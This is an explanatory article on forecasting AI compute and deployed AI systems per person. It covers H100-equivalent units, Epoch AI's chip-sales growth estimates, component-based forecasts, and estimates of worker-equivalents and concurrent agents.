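# Forecasting AI Compute and Deployed AI Systems per Person: Trend Extrapolation and Its Critics

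## What "AI per person" can mean

Artificial intelligence systems such as chatbots and coding assistants run on specialised chips, most of them in large data centres. Companies have bought these chips in fast-growing numbers since 2022, and forecasters use that growth to estimate how much AI the world will have later in the decade. They usually rely on trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past values of a quantity and extending it. Dividing the result by the number of people alive gives an estimate of how much AI there will be for each person in a given year, such as 2030.

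Critics of trend extrapolation mainly object that ownership and use of most goods level off once nearly everyone who wants them has them, and that a fitted curve leaves out the causes of growth, such as falling prices or a ready supply of electricity. The strength of these objections depends a good deal on what the forecaster is counting, because "AI per person" can mean at least four different things.

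Compute stock per person is all the AI compute installed at a given date, divided by the population. AI compute here means the processing capacity of specialised AI chips. Outsiders can estimate it fairly well from chip sales, which Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Of the quantities that "AI per person" can mean, this one is the least closely related to what users notice.

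Tokens per person measures output. A token is the unit of text a language model reads or writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. Blackwell was Nvidia's main generation of chips in 2025. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that if all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of that year ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model, they could produce between 150,000 and 7 million output tokens a month for each person on earth.

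The number of running AI systems per person is the number of model instances running at one moment, divided by the population. Many of the instances that interest forecasters are AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps. A single rack of chips can serve hundreds of instances at once, so counting chips is not enough to determine how many systems are running.

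Adoption share is the fraction of a population that uses AI within a stated period, such as a week or a month. Unlike the other quantities, it has a fixed upper limit of 100%. If everyone in a country already uses a chatbot every week, adoption cannot grow any further, but residents might still use ten times as many tokens.

### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be a useful measure of computing power. Forecasters therefore use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a chip's rated speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert a batch of chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. (Eight-bit numbers are a low-precision format that AI developers now use widely.) Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*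 (2026) gives the H100's rating as 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or almost two quadrillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times that rated speed, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia's older A100 counts as slightly less than a third of an H100e.

The unit's main weakness is that a chip's rated speed does not measure its useful output. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, treated rated performance as a strong proxy for inference (running a trained model to produce output) as well as for training. Later measurements weaken that assumption. A language model processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, but it produces its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) from memory, along with stored data about the text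 so far. Memory speed usually limits this step, so much of the chip's rated arithmetic capacity goes unused. Nvidia's GB300 racks are rated 50% faster than its GB200 racks at 4-bit arithmetic, but both move data from memory at 576 terabytes a second.

Epoch AI fitted a model of this process to 111 benchmark runs. In the best fit, the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Input length made a larger difference. The world's Blackwell chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, but about 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, which long coding sessions easily reach. The rate differs fortyfold even though the number of H100e is the same.

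The mismatch also distorts growth rates. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied that index to the chip sales data and found that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. A forecaster who watched only H100e would have missed a large part of that year's gain. Forecasters still use H100e mainly because they can compute it from a specification sheet and a sales estimate, without data on how anyone uses the chip.

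### Growth factors and doubling times

A growth factor is the number that multiplies a quantity over one year. If the factor is g, a quantity that starts at Q stands at Q × g^t after t years. Many writers prefer to quote a doubling time, which follows directly. The quantity doubles after m months when g^(m/12) = 2, and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

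Epoch AI's figure for growth in compute additions, meaning the AI compute newly sold in each quarter, is 2.5× per year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly additions double about every nine months (12 × ln 2 / ln 2.5 = 12 × 0.693 / 0.916 ≈ 9.1).

Small disagreements about g compound into large differences. Over four years, a quantity grows 39-fold at 2.5× per year and 81-fold at 3× per year.

### A baseline for the end of 2025

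In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100e, or one for every 550 people, given a population of about 8.2 billion. Epoch AI's newer *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a higher estimate of roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or one for every 410 people.

However, chips take time to install after they are sold. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it takes two.

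| Stock at the end of 2025 | H100e | People per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 million | 410 |
| Running, one-quarter lag | 16 million | 510 |
| Running, two-quarter lag | 12 million | 680 |

These numbers are rough and date quickly. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for its sales estimates mostly span a factor of about two, and its totals leave out smaller chip designers and do not subtract retired chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of everything sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

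One H100e for every 410 people is about 4.8 trillion rated operations per second per person. The chips in the January estimate would draw a little over 10 gigawatts, or just over one watt per person. Counting the servers and buildings around them roughly doubles that.

Dividing by population barely changes a growth rate, because population grows by less than 1% a year. If the compute stock grows 2.5× a year and population grows 0.9%, compute per person grows 2.48× a year, and its doubling time is about three days longer than that of the total stock.

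What the division does change is the comparison with a possible ceiling, the level at which a growth curve flattens. Twenty million H100e is a number with no obvious top. One for every 410 people at least invites a comparison with phones or cars, and the stock would have to double between eight and nine times to reach one each. It is doubtful that one each means much as a limit, since hundreds of people can share a chip that none of them owns. (The average also hides a very uneven spread: 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.)

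Tokens allow a better-grounded comparison. Someone who reads 250 words a minute reads about 20,000 tokens in an hour, or about 600,000 tokens a month at an hour a day. That is within the range that Blackwell chips could have supplied for every person alive at the end of 2025. If people had to read everything AI systems write, AI output per person would be close to its limit.

### How the quantities fit together

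Three of the terms so far combine in an identity:

inference compute per person = adoption share × tokens per user × compute per token

By definition, operations per person equal users per person times tokens per user times operations per token. Tokens per user is one measure of how intensively people use AI. Operations per token depend mostly on the model. Epoch AI counts two operations, one multiplication and one addition, for each weight the model activates. Kimi K2.6 activates 32 billion weights for each token, which makes 64 billion operations, and long texts add more.

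The newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers together process about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, probably counting both input and output. That is about 1.6 million tokens a month for each person in the world. At 64 billion operations a token, this traffic would need roughly 40 billion operations a second per person. The chips running at the end of 2025 had a rated capacity of nearly 4 trillion operations a second per person, about a hundred times as much.

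Some of the world's AI chips are idle at any given hour because providers need spare capacity for busy periods, but the identity's result does not imply that 99% are. Chips run well below their rated speed when they generate text, and the leading commercial models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. A great deal of compute is also used for work other than answering chatbot requests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's running total at the end of that year. Smaller language-model companies account for some of the rest, as do image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems. Outside estimates for mid-2025 had Meta dividing its chips about equally between frontier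 AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, so a person who scrolls through Instagram uses AI compute even if they have never opened a chatbot. The identity's result equals the compute stock per person only after adding training, research, these other uses and idle capacity.

The identity is useful for judging forecasts because its terms' growth factors multiply. If half of a population already uses AI, adoption can at most double. At 2.5× a year, inference compute per person would rise 39-fold in four years, so even if adoption doubled, tokens per user and compute per token would together have to grow about 20-fold.

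Those two can move in opposite directions because developers keep getting small models to do what only large ones could do before, which lowers the compute needed per token. Epoch AI finds that token traffic has been growing about 10× a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4× a year. Both trends can continue only if compute per token falls, or if providers use spare capacity or move chips from other work.

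Tokens per user is the awkward term because automated use has no human user behind each request. An agent can run for hours on one instruction, and a company's software may call a model all night. A forecaster can assign those tokens to whoever started the process or count automated use separately. If the tokens are assigned to a person, the term is no longer limited by how much that person can read. Meta's 85,000 employees reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in a single month. Epoch AI derives from that total about 1 million output tokens per employee per day, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

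## Projecting the stock of AI compute

A projection of AI compute per person requires a starting stock, a growth factor and a population. The 2030 population is easy to forecast, and estimates of the stock at the end of 2025 differ by less than a factor of two, so most of the disagreement is about the growth factor. The main public estimates of that factor come from Epoch AI's data on chip sales.

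### From revenue to a trend line

Nvidia reports its revenue from data-centre computing every quarter but seldom says how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the number of chips from this revenue, which rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. It allocates the revenue to chip models, mostly based on Nvidia's comments to investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to get the number of chips, which it converts to H100e.

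For example, Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia took in about $19.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025 from the B200, the first widely sold Blackwell chip. At an average of $37,000 each, that is about 520,000 chips. A B200 in its usual server has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, so these chips added about 1.3 million H100e.

The prices are the weakest part of this calculation. Epoch AI gives a range of $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200, which it calls "somewhat unprincipled". Shipment figures from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, provide a good check on the results. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.5 million Blackwells.

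Other makers disclose less. For Google's chips, Epoch AI estimates how much Google pays its supplier Broadcom, then divides by a price per chip estimated from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon it relies mainly on a company statement about one generation of chips, and for Huawei on outside analysts' estimates of volume. It has the least confidence in the Amazon figures.

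Once there is a total for each quarter, the trend is a matter of simple regression. A quantity that grows by a constant factor follows a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale, so Epoch AI fits

ln A(t) = a + b × t

where A(t) is the compute sold in a quarter and t is time in years. The growth factor is e^b. A slope of 1.19, for example, corresponds to 3.3× a year. The uncertainty in b gives the 90% interval.

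Working with logarithms makes the growth factor more reliable than the level. If every estimated price were 20% too high, every quarter's chip count would be too low by the same proportion, and the line would shift down without changing its slope. Only errors that change over time affect the growth factor. The undercount of Blackwells may be one such error, because they arrived late in the period and missing some of them would make growth look a little slower than it was.

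### Successive estimates

Epoch AI has published several growth factors since 2025. They are easy to confuse because some describe the stock of compute and others describe additions to it.

| Data up to | Chips covered | Quantity fitted | Period | Growth factor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Nvidia | Stock | Since 2019 | 2.3× (2.2–2.5×) |
| End of 2025 | All major makers | Additions | Since 2022 | 3.3× (2.7–4.1×) |
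| Mid-2026 | All major makers | Additions | 2023 only | about 6× |
| Mid-2026 | All major makers | Additions | Since 2024 | about 2.5× |

The Nvidia estimate used a different method from the later ones. Epoch AI took a database of known AI data centres, worked out which chips they had installed in each quarter, and scaled the result up to match Nvidia's revenue, since the database covered only about a fifth of the spending. It then subtracted chips that had probably failed, assuming an average life of five years, and fitted a trend line to the remaining chips. The resulting growth factor of 2.3× is therefore for the stock, which had reached about 4 million H100e. The factor barely changed when Epoch AI assumed a life of three or nine years, or varied the delay between sale and first use. Adding the data up by year instead of by quarter lowered it to 2.1×.

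The 3.3× estimate of January 2026 is the one most likely to mislead. Epoch AI's headline describes it as growth in total available computing capacity, but the regression uses the compute sold in each quarter, so it measures growth in additions to capacity. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), also applies this growth rate to the total stock, reporting that global AI compute capacity has grown 3.3× a year to reach 17.1 million H100e.

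The data also omit some early sales. They begin in 2022 for Nvidia and late 2022 for Google, but only in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose earlier sales therefore count as zero. Epoch AI thought this would have little effect because those three companies made less than 10% of AI chips in early 2024. But in the table that accompanies the fit, they account for about 25% of the compute sold in the first quarter of that year. Total additions in that table rise 4.1-fold from 2023 to 2024, while additions from Nvidia and Google alone rise 3.1-fold. True growth in 2024 was probably between the two, and the 3.3× trend is probably a little too steep.

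A larger objection to the 3.3× figure is that growth was not steady over the period. Quarterly additions rose about sixfold, from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, as the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 led companies to seek H100s. Epoch AI's analysis of October 2026 treats 2023 separately and finds growth of about 2.5× a year since then. A single trend line through the whole period averages the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed, so anyone who extends it to 2030 is in effect assuming that similar surges will keep happening.

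The newer estimate of 2.5× is below the older 90% interval, which starts at 2.7×. This can happen because the interval measures only how precisely the data determine the slope if growth followed one constant rate throughout. It does not allow for the rate changing, either within the data or after they end. A change in the rate is the main risk for a five-year forecast, so the interval gives little reason for confidence in one.

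Some evidence indicates that additions have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI did not find the slowdown statistically significant and suggests that it may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not booked any revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

Measured growth in compute depends heavily on when new chip generations arrive. According to the January table, Nvidia's AI chip sales fell slightly, from about 1.07 million in the third quarter of 2024 to 1.03 million in the third quarter of 2025, but the compute in those chips rose 2.9-fold because Blackwells had replaced most of the Hoppers. A trend fit that ends just before a new generation arrives will tend to understate growth, and one that ends in the middle of a changeover will tend to overstate it. These errors should even out over several generations. Epoch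 AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, attributes the growth since 2024 to both higher manufacturing volumes and more powerful chips.

Shipments of Google's chips have grown just as unevenly. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, double the second-quarter figure and 2.5 times the January estimate for the third quarter of 2025. That year-over-year growth matches the worldwide trend, but a forecaster measuring it one quarter earlier would have found much slower growth.

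### Why the stock follows additions

Most of the recent estimates describe additions to the stock of AI compute, but compute per person depends on the stock itself. If additions grow by a steady factor, the stock eventually grows by the same factor, whatever its initial size.

Suppose the stock is S₀ today, that companies add A in the coming year, and that additions grow by a factor g each year after that. After n years the stock is

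Sₙ = S₀ + A × (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹)

The bracket is a geometric series, which sums to (gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1). Writing K for A/(g − 1) and collecting terms gives

Sₙ = K × gⁿ + (S₀ − K)

The term S₀ − K is constant, and the term K × gⁿ is multiplied by g each year. If g is greater than 1, K × gⁿ before long makes up almost all of the stock, and the ratio of one year's stock to the last approaches g. If additions stopped growing, the stock would increase by the same amount each year, and its growth factor would fall towards 1.

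The convergence is quick with real numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of chips sold tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100e, so about 13 million were new. It also estimates that additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. If additions then grow 2.5× a year, they will reach 33 million in 2026, and the stock will grow as follows:

| Year | Additions (H100e) | Stock at end of year (H100e) | Growth in stock |
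|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 million | 53 million | 2.67× |
| 2027 | 83 million | 137 million | 2.56× |
| 2028 | 208 million | 345 million | 2.52× |

Growth in the stock also lags behind changes in sales, whether upwards or downwards. In Epoch AI's Nvidia data, the stock grew only about 1.7-fold between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, while additions across the industry were growing sixfold. The stock grew more slowly because older chips still outweighed the new ones. A year later, it was growing 2.7-fold.

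Retirements have little effect on the projected stock when growth is fast. If a fixed fraction of the stock goes out of service each year, the stock's annual growth factor still converges on g, but the stock is smaller. At 2.5× a year, retiring a fifth of the stock annually would leave it about 12% smaller in the long run. If every chip instead lasted exactly five years, the loss would be about 1%, because few of the chips ever sold would be that old. Epoch AI's decision to ignore retirements in its sales data is therefore reasonable as long as growth stays fast. At 1.25× a year, chips more than five years old would make up a third of all those ever sold, and their lifespan would matter a good deal.

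### Forecasts built from components

Instead of fitting a line, forecasters can estimate the factors that determine chip output and multiply them together. Dean did this in April 2025 for the *AI 2027* scenario, dividing growth into chip efficiency (performance per unit of chip area) and production (the total area of AI chips produced).

Dean projected efficiency by extending a historical trend of 1.35× a year, which he compared with Nvidia's plans. He expected the Rubin chip, coming three years after the H100, to be about six times as fast but with 2.4 times the area. That is a gain of 2.5× per unit of area, or almost exactly 1.35× a year.

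To project production, Dean looked for the slowest part of the supply chain. He ruled out silicon wafer production because AI chips had used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2023. He identified advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory as the constraints. TSMC had announced plans to expand packaging 1.6× a year, and the memory maker SK Hynix was projecting similar growth in demand. Dean expected packaging and memory output to grow faster than that, doubling every year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which gave roughly 1.65× a year.

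Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives 2.23, which Dean rounded to 2.25×. On that basis, he expected the world's stock to rise from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026, and 100 million at the end of 2027.

Dean's forecast has been close so far. He predicted 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 20 million had been sold by then and about 16 million were running, assuming installation takes three months. The end of 2026 is harder to judge because companies have yet to report their last sales of the year. If additions grew 2.5× in 2026, about 53 million H100e will have been sold by the end of December and about 42 million will be running. Dean's forecast of 40 million would then be nearly right, because he was forecasting "available" compute, which is closer in meaning to the running total.

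If Epoch AI's figures are right, the forecast for the end of 2025 was roughly accurate partly because two errors offset each other. Dean estimated the stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, whereas Epoch AI's later figures imply a little under 7 million. He also expected it to slightly more than double in 2025, whereas Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. The match at the end of 2025 therefore supports his estimate of the stock more than his growth factor. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected capacity to grow two- to threefold during the year, based on technology companies' spending plans and the falling cost of compute. Dean's 2.25× is in the lower half of that range.

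Unlike a line fitted to past sales, a forecast built from components can account for a specific reason that growth might slow. Dean expected wafers to become the constraint after 2027, which would cut growth in production from 1.65× to about 1.25× a year.

*Europe 2031*, a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, builds on the *AI 2027* compute forecast but has growth slowing from 3.4× a year historically to about 2.2× now and 1.25× by 2031. The main reason is a shortage of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used in chipmaking. The scenario projects that world AI compute capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts by 2031, or from under 4 watts per person to more than 40.

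A gigawatt supports more computing each year because chips are becoming more efficient. Epoch AI finds that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient annually. If the whole stock improves at that rate for five years, a 12-fold rise in power becomes a 66-fold rise in compute, or about 2.3× a year. Dean's 2.25× a year would give roughly the same five-year increase in H100e if it continued. By 2031, growth in compute would slow to about 1.75× a year (1.25 × 1.4), close to the 1.7× that Dean's figures imply once wafers become the constraint (1.25 × 1.35).

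### Compute per person at the end of 2030

The projection itself takes one line. With 15 million H100e at the end of 2025, five years of growth and about 8.5 billion people in 2030,

H100e per person = (15 million × g⁵) / 8.5 billion

Fifteen million is Epoch AI's January figure, which is close to its later estimate of what was actually running.

| Growth factor | Basis | Stock at end of 2030 (H100e) | H100e per person |
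|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25× | Dean's components | 0.87 billion | 0.10 |
| 2.5× | Additions since 2024 | 1.5 billion | 0.17 |
| 3.3× | Additions since 2022 | 5.9 billion | 0.69 |

Even the lowest of these projections is more than fifty times the stock at the end of 2025. Growth of 2.25× a year would give one H100e for every ten people, and growth of 3.3× a year would give one for every 1.5 people.

The highest answer is nearly seven times the lowest. The choice of fitting window alone accounts for a factor of four. The 2.5× and 3.3× trends both describe additions and use Epoch AI's sales data, and they differ mainly in whether the fitted line begins in 2024 or 2022. The 90% interval around 3.3× gives an even wider range, from 0.25 H100e per person at 2.7× to 2.0 at 4.1×. Errors in g compound over five years, so a growth factor that is 10% too high produces a stock that is 61% too high.

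The starting stock matters much less. Starting from 20 million H100e raises every result by a third, and starting from 12 million lowers it by a fifth. At 2.5× a year, the gap between 12 and 20 million is less than seven months of growth. Applying the growth factor for additions to the whole stock has an even smaller effect. Adding each year's additions separately, as in the example that began with 20 million H100e, gives a 2030 total about 11% higher than multiplying the stock by 2.5 five times.

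The 3.3× growth factor has the weakest support of the three, because it depends on the surge of 2023 and the data published since then have come in below it. The 2.5× figure describes the most recent sales and is the natural choice for extending the trend. Using it still assumes that growth will stay constant for five years, and both of the forecasts built from components have growth slowing before 2031. If production growth falls to 1.25× a year after 2027, as Dean expected, while efficiency keeps improving 1.35× a year, his 100 million H100e at the end of 2027 becomes about 660 million at the end of 2030, or 0.08 per person. The *Europe 2031* power forecast, converted to compute as described above, gives about 0.12 per person. Whether there will be enough money, chips and electricity to reach any of these totals is a large and separate question.

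The disagreement looks smaller when expressed in dates. The world would reach one H100e per person in spring 2031 at 3.3× a year, in late 2032 at 2.5× and in autumn 2033 at 2.25×. A sevenfold difference in 2030 amounts to a delay of about two and a half years if growth continues. If growth slows to the 1.25× a year that *Europe 2031* gives for power in 2031, plus efficiency gains, the later dates are delayed more than the earlier ones, because more of the growth they depend on is still to come.

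## From chips to running AI systems

A forecaster who knows how many H100e there will be per person still does not know how many AI systems those chips will run. To find out, forecasters estimate how many tokens the hardware can produce and divide by the number that one system uses:

number of AI systems = tokens the hardware can produce per day ÷ tokens one system uses per day

Forecasters choose a divisor based on what they want to count. They can divide total token output by the output of one running session to get the number of agents that can run at once, or by the tokens an AI needs to do a person's daily work to get the number of worker-equivalents. A worker-equivalent is the amount of AI activity judged equal to one full-time human worker, on tasks the AI can do. Epoch AI published an estimate of worker-equivalents in October 2025 and one of concurrent agents a year later, and the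 two are easy to confuse.

### OpenAI's worker-equivalents in 2025

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate covered only OpenAI and assumed that all of the company's output came from GPT-5, then its leading model. Epoch AI estimated the number of tokens per day in two ways.

One estimate of how many tokens OpenAI could produce a day started from its hardware. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models for users and the rest for training and experiments. Epoch AI assumed that these 480,000 reached between 5% and 30% of their rated speed, which gave about 10²⁵ operations a day. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, so Epoch AI guessed that the model activates 50 to 300 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could produce between 17 and 100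 trillion tokens a day.

The other method started from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier. At that growth rate, it would have handled about 4 billion a day by September. Epoch AI assumed 4,000 tokens per message, or 16 trillion tokens a day. It then added a quarter for the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, for a total of 20 trillion.

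A mixture of the two approaches gave a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI. Epoch AI found this comparable to Google's total, which was reportedly 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day (Epoch AI gives 35 trillion). The comparison is weaker than it looks because Google's published totals very likely include input tokens, according to Epoch AI's later work. If Google's models processed eight input tokens for every output token, they generated only about 3.5 trillion output tokens a day, less than a fifth of the OpenAI estimate.

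The divisor is harder to estimate. Epoch AI first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day, that is 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. However, this assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also used tests by METR, which measures whether AI models can complete software tasks that take people a known length of time. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full working day.

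| Tokens per worker per day | Basis | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 80 million |
| 800,000 | Software tasks, low token use | 24 million |
| 8 million | Software tasks, high token use | 2.4 million |

Combining the approaches gave a median of 7 million worker-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is close to the geometric mean of the two software figures (7.5 million), so the measured tasks seem to determine the median, while the thinking-speed figure mainly raises the upper end of the interval. Epoch AI kept both approaches because the number of model tokens equivalent to one human token varies so much from task to task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a person would use thinking about it.

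Seven million worker-equivalents is about one for every 1,200 people, or one for every 500 of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. The interval runs from one per 20,000 people to one per 27. The central estimate does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs include tasks that GPT-5 could not do at all.

The estimate is also out of date. Epoch AI later estimated OpenAI's total compute at about 1.7 million H100e, based on the data centre power capacity that OpenAI disclosed. If nothing else had changed, that would raise the median to about 11 million.

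### Why dividing by a brain gives about 100,000

Some forecasters divide the available compute by an estimate of the human brain's processing speed instead of counting tokens. Epoch AI tried this for comparison, using 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would support about 116,000 workers, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. This is about 60 times smaller than Epoch AI's own estimate of seven million, not around 500 times smaller as Epoch AI states.

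Part of the remaining factor of 60 comes from working hours. In the brain calculation, each worker uses 24 hours of computing a day, although employees work for about eight. Counting only working hours triples the result to about 350,000, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

Most of what remains comes from assuming that an AI needs as many operations as a brain to do the same job. Language models do not simulate brains, and there is no particular reason to expect them to need the same amount of compute. At Epoch AI's median, a worker-equivalent uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a day, a figure that at least has some connection to how many tokens a real model used on real tasks. The brain's speed is very uncertain, and the estimated number of workers is inversely proportional to it. A brain performing 10¹³ operations a second would imply about 12 million workers, and one performing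 10¹⁷ would imply about 1,200. The method might be useful for a future system that needed as much compute as a brain, but for existing models the token counts are much better evidence.

### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

Epoch AI's newer estimate projects the number of AI agents across the whole industry. The estimate, described in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), starts from high-bandwidth memory because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI calculated how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be made with projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. It counts one agent as a single uninterrupted session on the kind of model that powers coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

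Stewart (2026), in the October 8 edition of *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the chips could run 30 to 170 million concurrent agents on frontier models. They could run 30 to 60 million on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, but about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

Epoch AI then converts agents into working hours. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent running continuously works as many hours as 4.2 employees. At that rate, 30 to 170 million agents would match the hours of 126 to 714 million employees. Stewart gives 140 to 720 million and Li and Bye give 140 to 700 million. Rounding could explain the differences (140 million employees would correspond to 33 million agents). The 1.9 billion cheaper agents would match the hours of 8 billion employees.

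The table shows the two Epoch AI estimates per person and per worker, assuming a world population of 8.2 billion in 2025 and 8.4 billion at the end of 2027, and a workforce of 3.6 billion.

| Estimate | Number | People for each one | Workers for each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's worker-equivalents, 2025 | 7 million | 1,200 | 510 |
| Frontier agents, end of 2027 | 30–170 million | 49–280 | 21–120 |
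| Their hours, as full-time employees | 140–720 million | 12–60 | 5–26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, end of 2027 | 1.9 billion | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Their hours, as full-time employees | 8 billion | 1.1 | 0.45 |

According to the summary's subtitle, the buildout could support "more AI agents than the US has workers". For frontier models, that is true only at the top of the range, since about 160 million people work in the United States. But even the bottom of the range supplies the hours of 140 million employees, which is more than the estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the country that Li and Bye cite.

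The step from chips to agents is the hardest to check. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, has a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf that replays recorded sessions of real coding agents. It runs more of them at once until the system can no longer give each one its first token quickly enough or maintain a minimum output speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a result of 57.5 concurrent agents per GB300 chip. If Epoch AI used a similar number for DeepSeek V4 Pro, its 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300-equivalents, or a little over 80 million H100e at roughly 2.5 H100e each. If annual additions grew 2.5× a year, they would total about 130 million H100e over the same three years. The two results agree reasonably well given how different the calculations are. On 33 million chips, the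 frontier estimates would come to between one and five agents per chip.

#### How much work the agents would do

Epoch AI's range assumes that every chip shipped in those three years runs agents day and night. Many of the chips will be used for training, research and other purposes instead. Slow data-centre construction could also delay when chips come online. If only a fifth of the compute ran agents, the frontier range would fall to between 6 and 34 million, or one agent for every 250 to 1,400 people.

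An hour of an agent's time is also different from an hour of a person's. Suppose an agent writes 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed that Epoch AI assumed in a separate study of inference. It then produces 126,000 tokens in an hour. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour's worth of human software work, so an agent-hour at that rate would achieve what a person does in somewhere between 8 and 75 minutes. On that basis, the nonstop frontier agents would do the work of roughly 18 to 900 million full-time employees, again only on tasks they can do. (This calculation combines figures for different models, so it gives only a rough idea of the uncertainty.)

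Newer models can do more of those tasks than GPT-5 could. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, but none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

#### Whether anyone would pay for them

Li and Bye treat demand as the main uncertainty. They note that leading developers' revenues have been growing fivefold a year and, at that pace, would reach an annual rate of roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But using all the chips would require $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, even if only 20% of the compute served paying customers at current API prices. Without that much demand, they say, there would be a glut of AI agents.

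The $1 trillion figure looks slightly high. Stewart puts annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Fivefold annual growth over the 15 months to the end of 2027 would bring their combined total to about $790 billion, so other developers would have to supply the rest.

The larger figures appear to rest on the estimate for Claude Fable 5, since both ranges span a factor of two. A fifth of 30 to 60 million agents is 6 to 12 million, and dividing $2.6 to $5.3 trillion among them gives about $440,000 per agent per year, or $50 an hour. In its 2025 estimate, Epoch AI assumed that a human software engineer costs $50 to $100 an hour and that GPT-5 could do an hour of the engineer's work for $1 to $10. Customers would have to value millions of agents at nearly as much per hour as an engineer, at all hours of the day.

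Current prices are unlikely to last. Stewart describes research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson which found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Cheaper agents would attract more customers, but each agent would bring in less money. The estimate of the number of agents is therefore much more useful as an upper limit on what the hardware can run than as a forecast of how many agents people will use.

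### Tokens per person and the growth of capacity

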